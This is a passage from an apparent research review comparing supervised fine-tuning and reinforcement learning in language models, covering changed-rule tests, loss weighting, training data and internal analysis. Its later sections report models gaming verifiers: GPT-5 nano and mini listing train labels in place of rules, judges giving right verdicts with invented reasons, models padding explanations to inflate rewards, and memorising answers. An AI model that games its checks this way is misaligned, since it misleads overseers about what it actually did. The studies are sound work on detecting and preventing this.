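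In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) tested this explanation on the card game and on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with the usual names for the moves, then tested them with new names, such as "1" for up and "2" for down. After SFT on answers alone, Qwen solved 98% of the puzzles with the usual names and none with the new ones.

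When the prompts used the new names but moves were scored by the old ones, Qwen solved 93% of the puzzles. It could still play Sokoban, but it ignored the instruction about names. Llama did the same in the card game, where it solved 71% of hands under the training rule. When told that face cards counted as 5, it solved none by that rule but 68% by the old card values.

To fix this, Lin and colleagues varied the instruction during training. For each Sokoban example, they replaced the names of the four moves with random words and explained those words in the prompt, so a model had to read the explanation to give the right answer. Models trained with SFT on this data solved 84% to 92% of the puzzles with new names, and none when their answers were scored by the old names.

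They also trained on written reasoning, with and without varied prompts. These are the results for Qwen:

| Training | Sokoban, usual names | Sokoban, new names | Sokoban, larger grid and two boxes | Cards, training rule | Cards, face cards as 11, 12, 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on answers | 98% | 0% | 19% | 61% | 6% |
| SFT on answers, varied prompts | 91% | 84–92% | 9% | 78% | 7% |
| SFT on reasoning | 100% | 22–80% | 28% | 95% | 86% |
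| SFT on reasoning, varied prompts | 100% | 97–100% | 40% | 96% | 89% |
| Short SFT on reasoning, then GRPO | 90% | 55–76% | 10% | 93% | 80% |

The last column shows the rule change that Chu and colleagues used, which counts face cards as 11, 12 and 13. Varied prompts alone hardly helped with it, but they raised Qwen's score from about 24% to about 70% when face cards counted as 5 or 7. Chu and colleagues' rule changes the meaning of the symbols and also requires arithmetic with larger numbers, and the model needed written reasoning to handle it. A low score on this test can therefore mean that the model ignored the rule or that it followed the rule but got the arithmetic wrong.

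With the right data, SFT did better than GRPO in these experiments, but the comparison favours SFT in several ways. The written reasoning came from another model, Qwen3-8B, which Lin and colleagues had first trained on each task with reinforcement learning. The GRPO runs were also weak. Llama, for example, reached only 43% on Sokoban even with the usual names. The researchers also reported the saved copy of each model with the best average test score, which helps any method whose scores peak and then fall. The result for varied prompts without reasoning is a fairer comparison, because a search program produced those answers without reinforcement learning.

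Lin and colleagues also ran SFT with a penalty for moving the parameters away from their original values. With the strongest penalty, Llama's success on Sokoban with new names rose from 0% to between 48% and 67%, while its success with the usual names fell from 92% to 77%. This supports the idea that the original model could follow such instructions and that SFT had overwritten the ability.

### The length of supervised training

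If SFT gradually overwrites an ability, the result of a comparison depends on when the SFT stops. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, repeated the card experiment and saved checkpoints throughout SFT. Under the changed rule, Llama's score peaked at checkpoint 140 of 1,100 and Qwen's at checkpoint 120 of 800. Both then declined, even though scores under the training rule kept rising. PPO restored much of the lost performance but did not raise either model above its earlier peak.

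An earlier paper by some of the same researchers, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, gives exact scores under the changed rule:

| Model | Best SFT checkpoint | End of SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 17.52% | 8.97% | 15.38% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 19.67% | 17.09% | 19.66% |

These percentages fit a test of 234 hands, on which Llama would have solved 41 at its peak, 21 after its decline and 36 after PPO. If so, the standard error is around 2.5 points, and Llama's decline is unlikely to be due to chance. But chance could easily explain Qwen's six-hand decline and the five-hand difference between Llama's peak and its score after PPO. Picking the best of many checkpoints also inflates the peak. The text-only card scores in Chu and colleagues fit a test of the same size, which would make their PPO gain eight hands.

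Still, the pattern suggests that a shorter SFT run might have done as well as PPO, even though the PPO model was better than the SFT model at the end of training. The loss on the training rule doesn't show when to stop SFT, because it keeps improving. PPO has the practical advantage of not requiring a search for the best checkpoint.

PPO helped only when it started between checkpoints 420 and 1,200, where Llama solved roughly 40% to 80% of the hands under the training rule. Jin and colleagues attribute this to PPO's need for both rewarded and unrewarded answers. Chu and colleagues found a similar limit. Their overtrained navigation model got fewer than 1% of moves right under the new commands, and it did not recover when they trained it with PPO.

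SFT performance does not always peak early. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that when models were trained on long written reasoning, their performance on other kinds of tasks first fell, then recovered and eventually passed that of the original model. Stopping early would have made SFT look worse. The paper also found that weaker models tended to copy the length of the reasoning without gaining its benefits.

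### Weighting answers by their probability

Two studies keep the supervised data and change the update. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, multiply the loss on each token by the probability that the model currently gives it:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \operatorname{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability the model assigns to the $t$-th token of the given answer, and "sg" means training treats the weight as a constant. Wu and colleagues attribute SFT's poor generalisation to the very large updates it makes when the given answer is unlikely, and their weight removes these updates.

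For a one-token answer, weighting the supervised gradient by the token's probability gives exactly the expected policy gradient with a 0/1 reward. For a longer answer, the policy gradient weights every token by the probability of the whole answer instead of by the token's own probability. If an answer has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, the policy gradient gives every token a weight of about 0.12, while per-token weighting gives each a weight of 0.9.

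Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 mathematics problems with solutions. The average score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on five mathematics tests rose from 15.92% to 18.01% with SFT and to 31.58% with the weighted loss. The weighted loss also beat SFT on average for the other four models.

In *One-Token Rollout* (Ming, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the model instead samples 256 candidates for the next token at every position of the given answer. A candidate that matches the given token earns a reward of 1, and any other earns −0.1. Training then moves on to the next position of the given answer, whatever the model sampled, so the earlier tokens are still always correct.

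Ming and colleagues trained five models on 5,000 mathematics problems and compared the results with SFT. Average scores were 1.2 to 8.6 points higher than with SFT in mathematics, 0.8 to 3.1 in programming and 0.3 to 1.4 on general reasoning. The researchers take this as strong evidence that on-policy data helps a model generalise.

The average update suggests another explanation. One can write the reward as −0.1 for every token plus an extra 1.1 for the given one. The constant −0.1 has no average effect, for the same reason that a baseline has none. If the model samples from its normal probabilities, what remains is

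$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\big[R(a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a)\big] = 1.1\; p_t\, \nabla_\theta \log p_t$$

which is 1.1 times the update that Wu and colleagues use. In practice, Ming and colleagues sample slightly more randomly than that, which also adds a small push towards tokens the model already favours. But the method never shows the model a new answer. Its success is evidence for weighting by probability, and it says little about the benefits of learning from one's own answers.

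On the parcels, this weighting would cause majority collapse in a model that can't compare the numbers, just as the policy gradient does. If the model samples its answers, its accuracy would rise even though it would understand parcels no better.

Some of the gain in mathematics could have a similar cause. Wu and colleagues sampled answers at the model's full randomness, which lowers a model's score if it keeps some probability on unlikely tokens. Ming and colleagues used less random sampling and mostly found smaller gains. Their models and data also differed, so this is only a suspicion, but testing with the most probable answer would help settle it. Neither study reports a test with changed rules like those in the card game.

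### The amount and source of the data

Reinforcement learning usually trains on many more answers than the SFT it is compared with. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested SFT with a similar number of answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems and tested it on five mathematics tests and twelve tests of other reasoning. GRPO raised the average on the mathematics tests from 42.7 to 50.9 and the average on the other tests from 33.8 to 43.8.

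GRPO sampled eight solutions for each problem. Hou and colleagues gave SFT four different amounts of data:

| SFT data | Number of examples | Result on other reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| One correct solution per problem | about 15,000 | worse than GRPO |
| The same, only for problems GRPO solved at least once | about 10,000 | better than with 15,000 |
| As many correct solutions per problem as GRPO found | about 39,000 | slightly below GRPO |
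| As many solutions as GRPO sampled, including wrong ones | about 138,000 | comparable to GRPO or better |

Solutions from the GRPO-trained copy of the model worked better as SFT data than those from the larger Qwen3-14B, and a mixture worked better than either. With 138,000 examples, 90% of them from the GRPO-trained copy, SFT did better than GRPO. This result weakens the idea that the supervised loss prevents generalisation. It is less useful as a guide to replacing reinforcement learning, because most of the data came from a model trained that way.

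Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more data to rare solution methods. They had a language model label the method used in each solution and found 138 different methods. Larger datasets contained more of the rare methods, and models trained on larger datasets used these methods more often in the tests.

They also prove a version of this for a simplified one-layer model in which each question has $K$ correct answers, each tied to a different clue. Each test question contains only one of the clues. SFT handles a clue almost perfectly if its answer made up at least $1/\log K$ of the training answers, but gets at most half right if the share was $1/K$ or less. The policy gradient handles every clue. However, the proof covers a single large update from a neutral start, so it can't show the loss of variety that Wang and colleagues found when policy-gradient training continued longer.

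The other reasoning scores need some caution. On the multiple-choice test MMLU-Pro, the original Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.2%, about what guessing among ten options would give, and the GRPO model scored 45.7%. But Ming and colleagues measured 42.31% for the same original model, so most of the apparent gain may come from giving answers in a form the scoring program can read. The model trained with SFT on a single Qwen3-14B solution per problem scored 1.1%, far below guessing, which also suggests a format problem. MMLU-Pro alone accounts for about 30% of GRPO's gain in the twelve-test average.

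A method without a reward helps isolate the effect of where the answers come from. In *TMS*, Khan, Liu and colleagues (2026) save ten copies of a model during ordinary SFT and have each copy answer the training questions. They then train a fresh copy of the original model on a mixture of these answers (75%) and the given ones (25%), without checking whether the model's answers are right.

The results on the mathematics dataset MATH with Qwen2.5-1.5B were:

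| Training | Correct on one attempt | Correct at least once in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.1% | 62.0% |
| SFT | 62.4% | 66.0% |
| Khan and colleagues' mixture | 62.8% | 74.0% |
| GRPO | 63.5% | 73.9% |

Ordinary SFT also damaged other abilities. As the MATH score rose, the score on ARC-C, a set of science questions, fell from 66.9% to 45.2%. Khan and colleagues report that their mixture preserved other abilities better than SFT did, but not as well as reinforcement learning. Training on text close to the model's own output thus seems to provide part of the protection that reinforcement learning does, even without a reward or a penalty for wrong answers.

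This kind of protection can't give a model an ability it never had. If a model guesses "yes" for 70% of the parcels, its unchecked answers contain the same guesses, and training on them teaches it to keep guessing.

### Separating the possible causes

Policy-gradient training differs from SFT in several ways at once, and these experiments add or remove different ones:

| Training | Who writes the answers | Weighted by probability | Wrong answers made less probable |
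|---|---|---|---|
| PPO or GRPO | the current model | yes, through sampling | yes |
| Varied prompts (Lin and colleagues) | a search program, for Sokoban | no | no |
| Weighted loss (Wu and colleagues) | people or other models | yes | no |
| One-token sampling (Ming and colleagues) | another model | yes | single tokens, slightly |
| All solutions (Hou and colleagues) | a GRPO-trained copy, a larger model or both | no | no, SFT imitates them |
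| Own earlier answers (Khan and colleagues) | mostly earlier copies of the model | no | no |

When instructions change after training, the diversity of the training data has the clearest effect. Training on varied prompts raised the Sokoban score from 0% to between 84% and 92% with the same loss. Chu and colleagues' conclusion that SFT causes memorisation regardless of the data is therefore too strong. Their additional examples included errors and corrections but never varied the relevant instruction.

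The evidence about training on the model's own answers is weaker and is mainly about whether the model keeps its old abilities. Weighting by probability improved mathematics scores, but its effect when the rules change after training is unknown.

The contribution of learning from wrong answers is the hardest to judge. Hou and colleagues found that SFT did better on other reasoning tasks after they added about 98,000 wrong solutions as examples to imitate, perhaps because many contained correct steps. SFT could therefore match GRPO on those tests without making wrong answers less probable. But none of these experiments removes only the negative weights from a policy gradient. The result also wouldn't carry over to one-word answers, since a wrong "yes" contains no correct steps to learn from.

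### What reinforcement learning adds after good examples

Practitioners often need to know whether reinforcement learning is worth adding after SFT. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) built 1,877 artificial tasks about failures in training AI models. Each task gives a faulty configuration and some log messages. The model being tested has to name the fault, calculate certain quantities and correct the settings. A program scores the answer and can give partial credit.

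They took some care to exclude shortcuts. In an early version, a keyword rule scored 1.000 because the prompts leaked the answers. After they fixed the leak, the rule scored 0.296. Some tasks also contained a prominent log message that pointed to the wrong fault. In a pilot, one pass of SFT raised the score on these tasks from 0.100 to 1.000, so supervised training could overcome a misleading cue when the examples contradicted it.

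In the same pilot, SFT raised the overall score of Qwen2.5-3B on a set of hard tasks from 0.311 to 0.785, while 15 steps of GRPO reached 0.314. The full experiment used two passes of SFT and 60 steps of GRPO:

| Test | Original model | GRPO only | SFT only | SFT, then GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 0.309 | 0.325 | 0.828 | 0.830 |
| New wordings and variants | 0.340 | 0.370 | 0.855 | 0.858 |

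Sagtani and Garg decided in advance to compare the tasks with calculations or interacting faults. On the hard set, GRPO after SFT added 0.22 points out of 100 (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51). On the new wordings and variants, it added 0.33 points (0.02 to 0.68), a gain that is probably real but very small.

The SFT model was still missing 17.2 points on the hard tasks. Sagtani and Garg suggest that GRPO could not correct the remaining errors because they were too consistent. GRPO gets no signal from a group of answers that all receive the same reward, and with partial credit this can happen even when every answer is partly right. For example, if a task has three equally weighted parts and the model gets the same part wrong in all eight samples, every sample scores 0.67 and every advantage is zero.

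If the error occurs in only four of the eight samples, the other four score 1. The average is 0.83, and the advantages are −1 for the samples with the error and +1 for those without it, so GRPO can reinforce the better answers. A correct example would help in both cases, because it contains the missing value even if the model never samples that value.

As evidence, Sagtani and Garg drew three answers per task after SFT. On 95 of the 160 hard tasks without a perfect average, all three earned the same score. But three samples can agree by chance. If a model gets the difficult part right 20% of the time, three samples will all earn the same score 52% of the time, compared with only 17% for groups of eight. Many of the 95 tasks could still have given GRPO something to learn from. Sagtani and Garg present the explanation as a hypothesis.

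The GRPO run was also short. At 16 tasks per step, its 60 steps covered 960 tasks, less than one pass through the 1,200 training tasks. The SFT examples were perfect because the program that generated the tasks also supplied the answers. Noisier examples or longer training could make reinforcement learning more valuable.

### What a changed-rule test can show

A model that passes a changed-rule test uses the instruction in the prompt rather than a fixed translation from symbols to answers, such as always treating a king as 10. Passing doesn't show that the training method created this ability. In Chu and colleagues' text navigation task, the model already chose 80.8% of moves correctly under the new commands before PPO started.

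A model that fails the test may still have learned more than its training examples. The SFT model for Sokoban failed every puzzle with new names, but it solved 64% of puzzles on a 10×10 grid after training only on 6×6 grids. The GRPO model solved 34% of the 10×10 puzzles. The SFT model had learned something general about pushing boxes but always expressed its moves in the same words.

A model can also pass the test while using a label-prior shortcut. Suppose a model trained to judge whether parcels are within a weight limit has learned to always give whichever label means "within the limit", without using the weight. If the prompt now asks for "A" when the parcel is within the limit and "B" when it isn't, the model follows the new label definitions but answers "A" for every parcel. If 70% of the parcels are within the limit, it still gets 70% right, as it did before the change.

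A test could change both the rule and the deciding feature to detect a model that always gives the same word or the same meaning. It would show the model a 4 kg parcel and a 6 kg parcel with the same 5 kg limit, once with the original labels and once with their meanings swapped. Either kind of fixed answer would get only two of the four questions right, and the model would have to answer all four correctly to pass. The studies described here did not use such a test, so their results are better evidence of whether a model follows new instructions than of whether it has stopped guessing from label frequencies.

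## When rewarding correct answers teaches a shortcut

Take again the model that compares the parcel's weight with the limit with probability $m$ and otherwise says "yes". Let $a_1$ be the share of questions on which comparing earns the reward, and $a_2$ the share on which saying "yes" does. If a single logit controls $m$, the policy gradient on that logit is

$$m(1-m)(a_1 - a_2)$$

This expression depends only on how often the verifier accepts each strategy's answers, not on how the strategy works. If 70% of the correct answers are "yes", a model that compares correctly 95% of the time has $a_1 = 0.95$, while always answering "yes" gives $a_2 = 0.70$. The difference is 0.25, so training favours comparing. In Mishra and colleagues' "always A" data, choosing A was always correct, so $a_2$ was 1 and training favoured that shortcut instead.

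### Listing labels instead of finding the rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found a shortcut of this kind in logic puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, and labels every train eastbound or westbound. The model has to write a short logical rule that picks out the eastbound trains, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The same rule can be written in many ways, so the usual verifier applies the rule and checks that every train gets the right label, rather than comparing texts.

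A plain list ("train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound") passes this check too. It copies the labels from the question, so it can't be used to classify a new train. GPT-5 mini wrote plain lists like this. In one puzzle, GPT-5 wrote its list as a rule that a train is eastbound if it contains any of several specific, named cars. These answers don't rely on label frequencies, but like a habitual "yes", they get the labels right without using the features that determine them.

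To detect the lists, Helff and colleagues rename all the trains and cars, keep the colours and other attributes, and apply the model's original answer to the renamed puzzle. A rule about red cars still works. A list fails, because it mentions a "train 0" that no longer exists. They count an answer as a shortcut if it passes on the original puzzle and fails on the renamed one. They gave 1,000 puzzles to each model, 250 of them in the hardest tier:

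| Model | Trained on verifiable rewards? | Real rules, hardest tier | Shortcuts, hardest tier | Shortcuts, all puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | presumably | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | presumably | 44% | 59 | 83 |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | presumably | 8% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | presumably | 3% | 184 | 368 |
| OLMo-3 32B | yes | 2% | 0 | 0 |
| OLMo-3.1 32B | yes | 2% | 7 | 13 |
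| Ministral-3 14B | no | 7% | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.5 | presumably not | 2% | 0 | 0 |

A verifier that checked only the labels would have given GPT-5 nano about 77% on the hardest puzzles instead of 3%.

Helff and colleagues conclude that the shortcut is specific to models trained by reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. None of the other models they tested produced any shortcuts, even though those models failed most of the hard puzzles. But a comparison of released models can't isolate the effect of the training method, since the models also differ in size, data and how long they reason. Helff and colleagues can also only presume how the GPT models were trained. OLMo-3 had this kind of training but produced no shortcuts at either 7 or 32 billion parameters, while GPT-5 nano alone produced about three quarters of the total. GPT-5 mini went from no shortcuts to 83 when it was allowed to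 reason for longer, with no change in its training.

Among the released models, the closest thing to a controlled comparison is between OLMo-3 32B and OLMo-3.1, which had the same setup but more reinforcement learning. OLMo-3.1 produced 13 shortcuts, while OLMo-3 produced none.

A separate training experiment is much better evidence. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model on the puzzles, with identical settings except for the verifier. The first verifier checked the labels on the original puzzle, and the second checked them on the renamed one. With the first verifier, scores on the original and renamed puzzles rose together until about step 250. After that, the original-puzzle score kept rising while the renamed-puzzle score levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of a maximum of 10. With the second verifier, the gap stayed near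 zero.

This shows that the weak verifier caused the shortcut. Both copies learned by reinforcement learning, so the comparison doesn't show that SFT would have avoided it. A training set of correct rules would give SFT no lists to imitate, but answers selected by the same weak verifier would probably include many.

### Wrong programs that did little harm

A flawed verifier doesn't always do this much damage. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model with GRPO on 250 programming tasks. In one set of runs, a program had to pass the task's original tests, about three per task, to earn the reward. In the other, it had to pass about a hundred automatically generated tests. The two sets were otherwise the same, and each used five random seeds.

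The original tests accepted many programs that the stricter ones rejected, which inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points. Zhang checked these programs and found that about 48% were wrong, while the rest failed the stricter tests for other reasons. Even so, after 400 steps, the models trained on the stricter tests were only 0.20 points better on new tasks than those trained on the original tests, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points. Two other small models also showed no large difference.

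The accepted errors existed before training, and their share didn't grow. The programs may differ from the train puzzles because a wrong program that passes three tests earns a reward on only one task, whereas listing the labels works on every puzzle. "Always yes" is more like listing the labels, since it earns the reward on 70% of the parcels. Zhang's models were small and the training fairly short, though, so a longer run could still produce a trick that works across tasks.

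### Dropping the written reasoning

Even with an accurate verifier, an outcome reward values written reasoning only for the answers it leads to. In *Policy Optimization Prefers The Path of Least Resistance*, Sanyal, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) trained six models of 4 to 12 billion parameters on mathematics, programming and logic, using three policy-gradient methods (GRPO, DAPO and REINFORCE++). The strict format required a block marked as thinking before a block marked as the answer. The flexible format let models choose whether to write any reasoning, accepting any mixture of the two blocks, including an answer block alone.

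In every flexible run, the models ended up writing only the answer block, which usually lowered accuracy. Of the 24 combinations of model and task in the paper's comparison, 21 scored lower than with the strict format, and the average loss was 3.6 points. The largest loss was on GSM8K, where Gemma-3 12B scored 86.4% instead of 94.6%.

Sanyal and colleagues call this a "Cognitive Shortcut", in which training discards explicit reasoning. Their three sample outputs don't clearly show this. In two, the answer block still contains worked steps, so the model dropped only the thinking label. In the third, it contains just a number. All three answers are wrong, while the strict model got the same problems right.

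A model can therefore stop writing a thinking block and still work out its answers from the question. The answer to a GSM8K problem can be almost any number, so a habit of giving common answers could not get 86% of new problems right. The models must still have been using the numbers in the question, whether in visible steps or inside the network. Visible reasoning doesn't prove that the answer depends on it, since Mishra and colleagues' models solved a problem correctly and then answered A anyway. Changing the numbers in a problem and checking whether the answer changes to match would be a better test than looking for a thinking block.

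Sanyal and colleagues explain the result by saying that policy-gradient training favors whatever part of the reward is easiest to learn. The reward sizes suggest a simpler reason. A correct answer earned 3 points and a wrong one lost 5, so the 6.9 percentage points of accuracy that Qwen2.5-7B gained on GSM8K from the strict format were worth about 0.55 reward points per question. An accepted format earned 3 points and any other lost 4. If a model broke the longer format on about 8% of its answers, the penalties would cancel out everything it gained from thinking. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, so this explanation is only a possibility.

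In another test, three mutually exclusive formats all earned the same reward, and every run settled on the easiest one. But that format accepted any text ending in a boxed answer, even a complete solution, and many of these models probably already finished mathematics problems that way. A policy gradient tends to amplify the more common of two equally rewarded outputs, as in Geodesic's analysis, so a preference for simplicity isn't needed to explain the result.

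### Paying for the right reasons

One remedy is to make the reward depend on the reasons as well as the answer. *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a model that judges which of two responses to a question is better. Longer responses are often better, so the model can pick the longer one, make up a plausible reason and be right much of the time.

Their judge first lists the differences between the two responses and marks which of them matter. It turns those into criteria, scores both responses on each one, and gives a verdict. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to do this with SFT on 50,000 examples written by a much larger model. They then ran 200 steps of GRPO with the reward

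$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} \times R_{\text{evidence}}$$

where $R_{\text{outcome}}$ is 1 for the right verdict and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{evidence}}$ measures how much of a reference list of reasons the judge found. If the list has four reasons and the judge fully matches two of them, a right verdict earns 0.5. A wrong verdict earns nothing, however good the reasons are. To stop the judge from gaming the second factor, each of its claims can match only one reference reason, and claims beyond the length of the reference list don't count.

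| Training | RewardBench | RM-Bench | Right verdicts without matching reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 84.2% | 73.5% | 11.5% |
| SFT, then outcome reward | 85.4% | 71.8% | 21.6% |
| SFT, then outcome plus evidence | 85.1% | 74.0% | 10.2% |
| SFT, then outcome times evidence | 86.1% | 76.1% | 5.1% |

The outcome reward slightly raised accuracy on one benchmark but nearly doubled the rate of correct verdicts reached for the wrong reasons. Accuracy fell on RM-Bench, which is designed to detect judges swayed by style. Multiplying the two rewards worked better than adding them, because adding them gave a judge some reward for plausible commentary on a wrong verdict.

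Unusually, there is an SFT model to compare with here, and reinforcement learning on outcomes made its reasons worse. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the update rule, because the SFT examples contained reasons to imitate, while the outcome reward didn't depend on them. The last column also needs care, because a language model wrote the reference reasons and the best-scoring judge had been trained to match reasons of that kind. The 2.6-point gain over SFT on RM-Bench doesn't have this problem, since that benchmark scores only the verdicts.

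Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, avoided model-written references by choosing a task where a program can calculate the true reasons. The task is to explain why a set of access rules allows or blocks an action by an AI agent. Each case has ten features, such as the tool and the user's role. Because there are only 124,416 possible cases, a program can find every smallest set of features that determines the decision regardless of the other features. If the decision were whether a parcel exceeds a weight limit, that set would contain the weight and the limit, but not the colour of the box.

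The exact reward checks the features a model cites against the ones that matter. It combines precision $P$ (the share of cited features that matter) and recall $R$ (the share of a sufficient set that the model cites) into $F_1 = 2PR/(P+R)$, with small penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. Arunkumar and colleagues took a 4-billion-parameter model already trained with SFT and gave it 150 steps of policy-gradient training in separate runs with different rewards. They used this check to score every run, but as the training reward in only some of them. On new sets of rules, the starting model scored 0.731.

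| Reward used in training | True score afterwards | Features cited late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact check of reasons | 0.838 and 0.905 | 3.9 and 3.8 |
| Language model as judge of reasons | 0.865 | 4.2 |
| Decision only | 0.714 | 4.6 |
| Recall only | 0.692 | 7.4 |
| Whether the cited features suffice | 0.667 and 0.639 | 7.5 and 8.6 |

(Two numbers in a cell are two separate runs.)

The decision-only reward is an outcome reward, and it could not rank good explanations above bad ones. In a check before training, it scored the worse of two explanations higher 50.4% of the time, counting ties as half. The model almost always stated the right decision from the start, so the answers within nearly every group earned the same reward, and 137 of the 150 steps provided no training signal. The quality of its reasons hardly changed in this run. In one later run with different software, the same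 reward did lower quality somewhat, so a lack of signal doesn't guarantee that quality will hold steady.

Rewards that scored the models' reasons but ignored precision did more harm than good. If three features decide a case and the model cites eight, including those three, the cited set is sufficient and recall is perfect, but precision is only 3/8 and the true score is about 0.55. The models learned to pad their explanations this way, and one finished with a reported reward of 0.94 but a true score of 0.667.

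Arunkumar and colleagues repeated the sufficiency experiment ten times with other software, models and settings. Every run ended below the matching run with the exact reward, but the gap was 0.02 to 0.10 instead of the original 0.22. Five planned attempts to explain the smaller gap failed, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Few tasks allow an exact process check, although the parcel task would.

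### Why guessing pays

A 0/1 outcome reward treats a wrong answer and "I don't know" as equally bad. A guess has some chance of being right, so it has the higher expected reward, and training pushes the model to guess. Bottman and Oblomkov work out how large a penalty for wrong answers would change this. Let a correct answer earn 1, "I don't know" 0 and a wrong answer $-\lambda$. If the model is right with probability $p$ when it answers, answering pays on average when

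$$p - (1-p)\lambda > 0, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \lambda < \frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $\lambda = 0$, this holds for any $p$ above zero. On the parcels, always saying "yes" is right 70% of the time, so saying "I don't know" is better only if the penalty is above about 2.33. For a model that compares the numbers and is right 95% of the time, answering is better than abstaining until the penalty reaches 19. With a penalty of 5, always saying "yes" earns −0.8 on average, abstaining earns 0 and comparing earns 0.7. A penalty in the right range can therefore make the label-prior shortcut score worse than abstaining while comparing still scores better, which a plain 0/1 reward can't do.

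A model that can't yet compare will learn to abstain, and may then stop producing the attempts from which it could learn. Bottman and Oblomkov tested the rule on GSM8K with a small Qwen model that was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered. At that accuracy, the rule predicts that the model should stop answering once the penalty exceeds about 2.3. The model kept answering with a penalty of about 2.9, but in two runs with a penalty of around 9, it ended up abstaining on nearly everything. The prediction was only approximate because training changes $p$. If a model improves quickly enough, answering can again earn more reward than abstaining before the model stops answering altogether.

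A similar imbalance arises when the verifier can confirm only one of the possible answers. In another of their experiments, a model had to judge whether a program was correct. It could answer "buggy" and give an input that makes the program fail, which the verifier could check, or answer "correct" and receive the reward unchecked. With equal rewards for both, a "buggy" answer that succeeds 73.5% of the time earns less on average than "correct", which is rewarded every time, even when the program is buggy.

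Raising the reward for confirmed bugs fixes this only up to a point. Before the training, two coding models called 80% and 74% of correct programs correct. These rates fell to 45% and 52% when the expected reward for an attempt to show a bug was three times that of the unchecked verdict. Before training, an update on one item shifted the verdict on nearly all items, as if it moved a single bias shared by the whole dataset. Changing the reward for one label can thus replace one habitual answer with the opposite one. The same could happen to a developer who compensates for unbalanced parcels with too large a reward for "no".

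### Memorising a small set of answers

With very few training questions, a model can earn a full reward by memorising the answers. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained models with GRPO on as few as eight problems and recorded when the reward saturated, meaning that it first came within 1% of its maximum. These are the results for eight mathematics problems, with gains in percentage points up to that step:

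| Model | Saturation step | Gain on MATH-500 | Gain on AMC | Gain on SCP-Hard (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 302 | 29.7 | 18.7 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 170 | 32.1 | 12.7 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 55 | 10.8 | 8.8 | 3.9 |

Llama learned the eight training problems far sooner than the Qwen models and improved the least on new ones. Rahman and colleagues take such fast saturation as a sign of memorising. When they trained models on data with some wrong answers, Llama's training reward rose in nearly the same way whatever the share of wrong answers. Sound reasoning doesn't lead to a wrong label, so the model was probably learning the labels.

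Saturation speed is still a rough guide to how much a model gains. Qwen2.5-1.5B saturated much earlier than the version with extra mathematics training but gained slightly more on MATH-500. On graph puzzles, Llama-3.1-8B saturated after 29 steps and Qwen2.5-Math-7B after 150. Llama gained more on one of the two tests of that skill (10.1 points against 8.3) and far less on the other (1.8 against 19.8).

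Rahman and colleagues also looked for a property of the models before reinforcement learning that would predict which ones generalise. They found that faithful reasoning did, meaning that the written steps logically support the final answer. Variety of answers did not, since Llama's answers were more varied than Qwen's. This fits the gradient at the start of the section, because rewarding correct answers strengthens whatever mostly produced them, whether that was steps that support the answers or something else.

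Llama and Qwen differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish that faithfulness is the cause. Rahman and colleagues provided stronger evidence by training two versions of a single base model, Llama-3.2-3B. One version received SFT on solutions with the reasoning written out, and the other received SFT on the same problems with only the final solutions. Reinforcement learning then generalised from few examples, from partly wrong labels and from rewards computed without any correct answers, but only in the version trained on written reasoning. Further pretraining on mathematics increased the benefit but couldn't replace the written reasoning.

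## What changes inside the model

Several groups have compared the internals of networks after SFT and after reinforcement learning, and mostly found that reinforcement learning changes them less. Whether that helps against a label-prior shortcut depends on whether the starting model already had the shortcut.

### How researchers measure a change

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier tokens, and a block called the MLP then processes each token separately. Both add their results to a running sum, the residual stream, and the model predicts the next token from the final sum.

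A circuit is a small set of a model's components that produces a particular behaviour. To find one, researchers can copy the activations of only some attention heads at a time from a question that mentions 6 kg into one that mentions 4 kg. The smallest set of heads that flips the answer is a candidate for the circuit that handles weight.

Single heads are hard to interpret because networks mix unrelated features in the same head or neuron, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network meant to separate them. It learns to rebuild the first network's activations from a large dictionary of directions, called features, using only a few at a time. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), Du, Tang and colleagues allow 32 of the 12,288 features at a time. Researchers name a feature after the text on which it is most active. A crosscoder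 builds one dictionary for several models, so researchers can compare how much each model uses the same feature.

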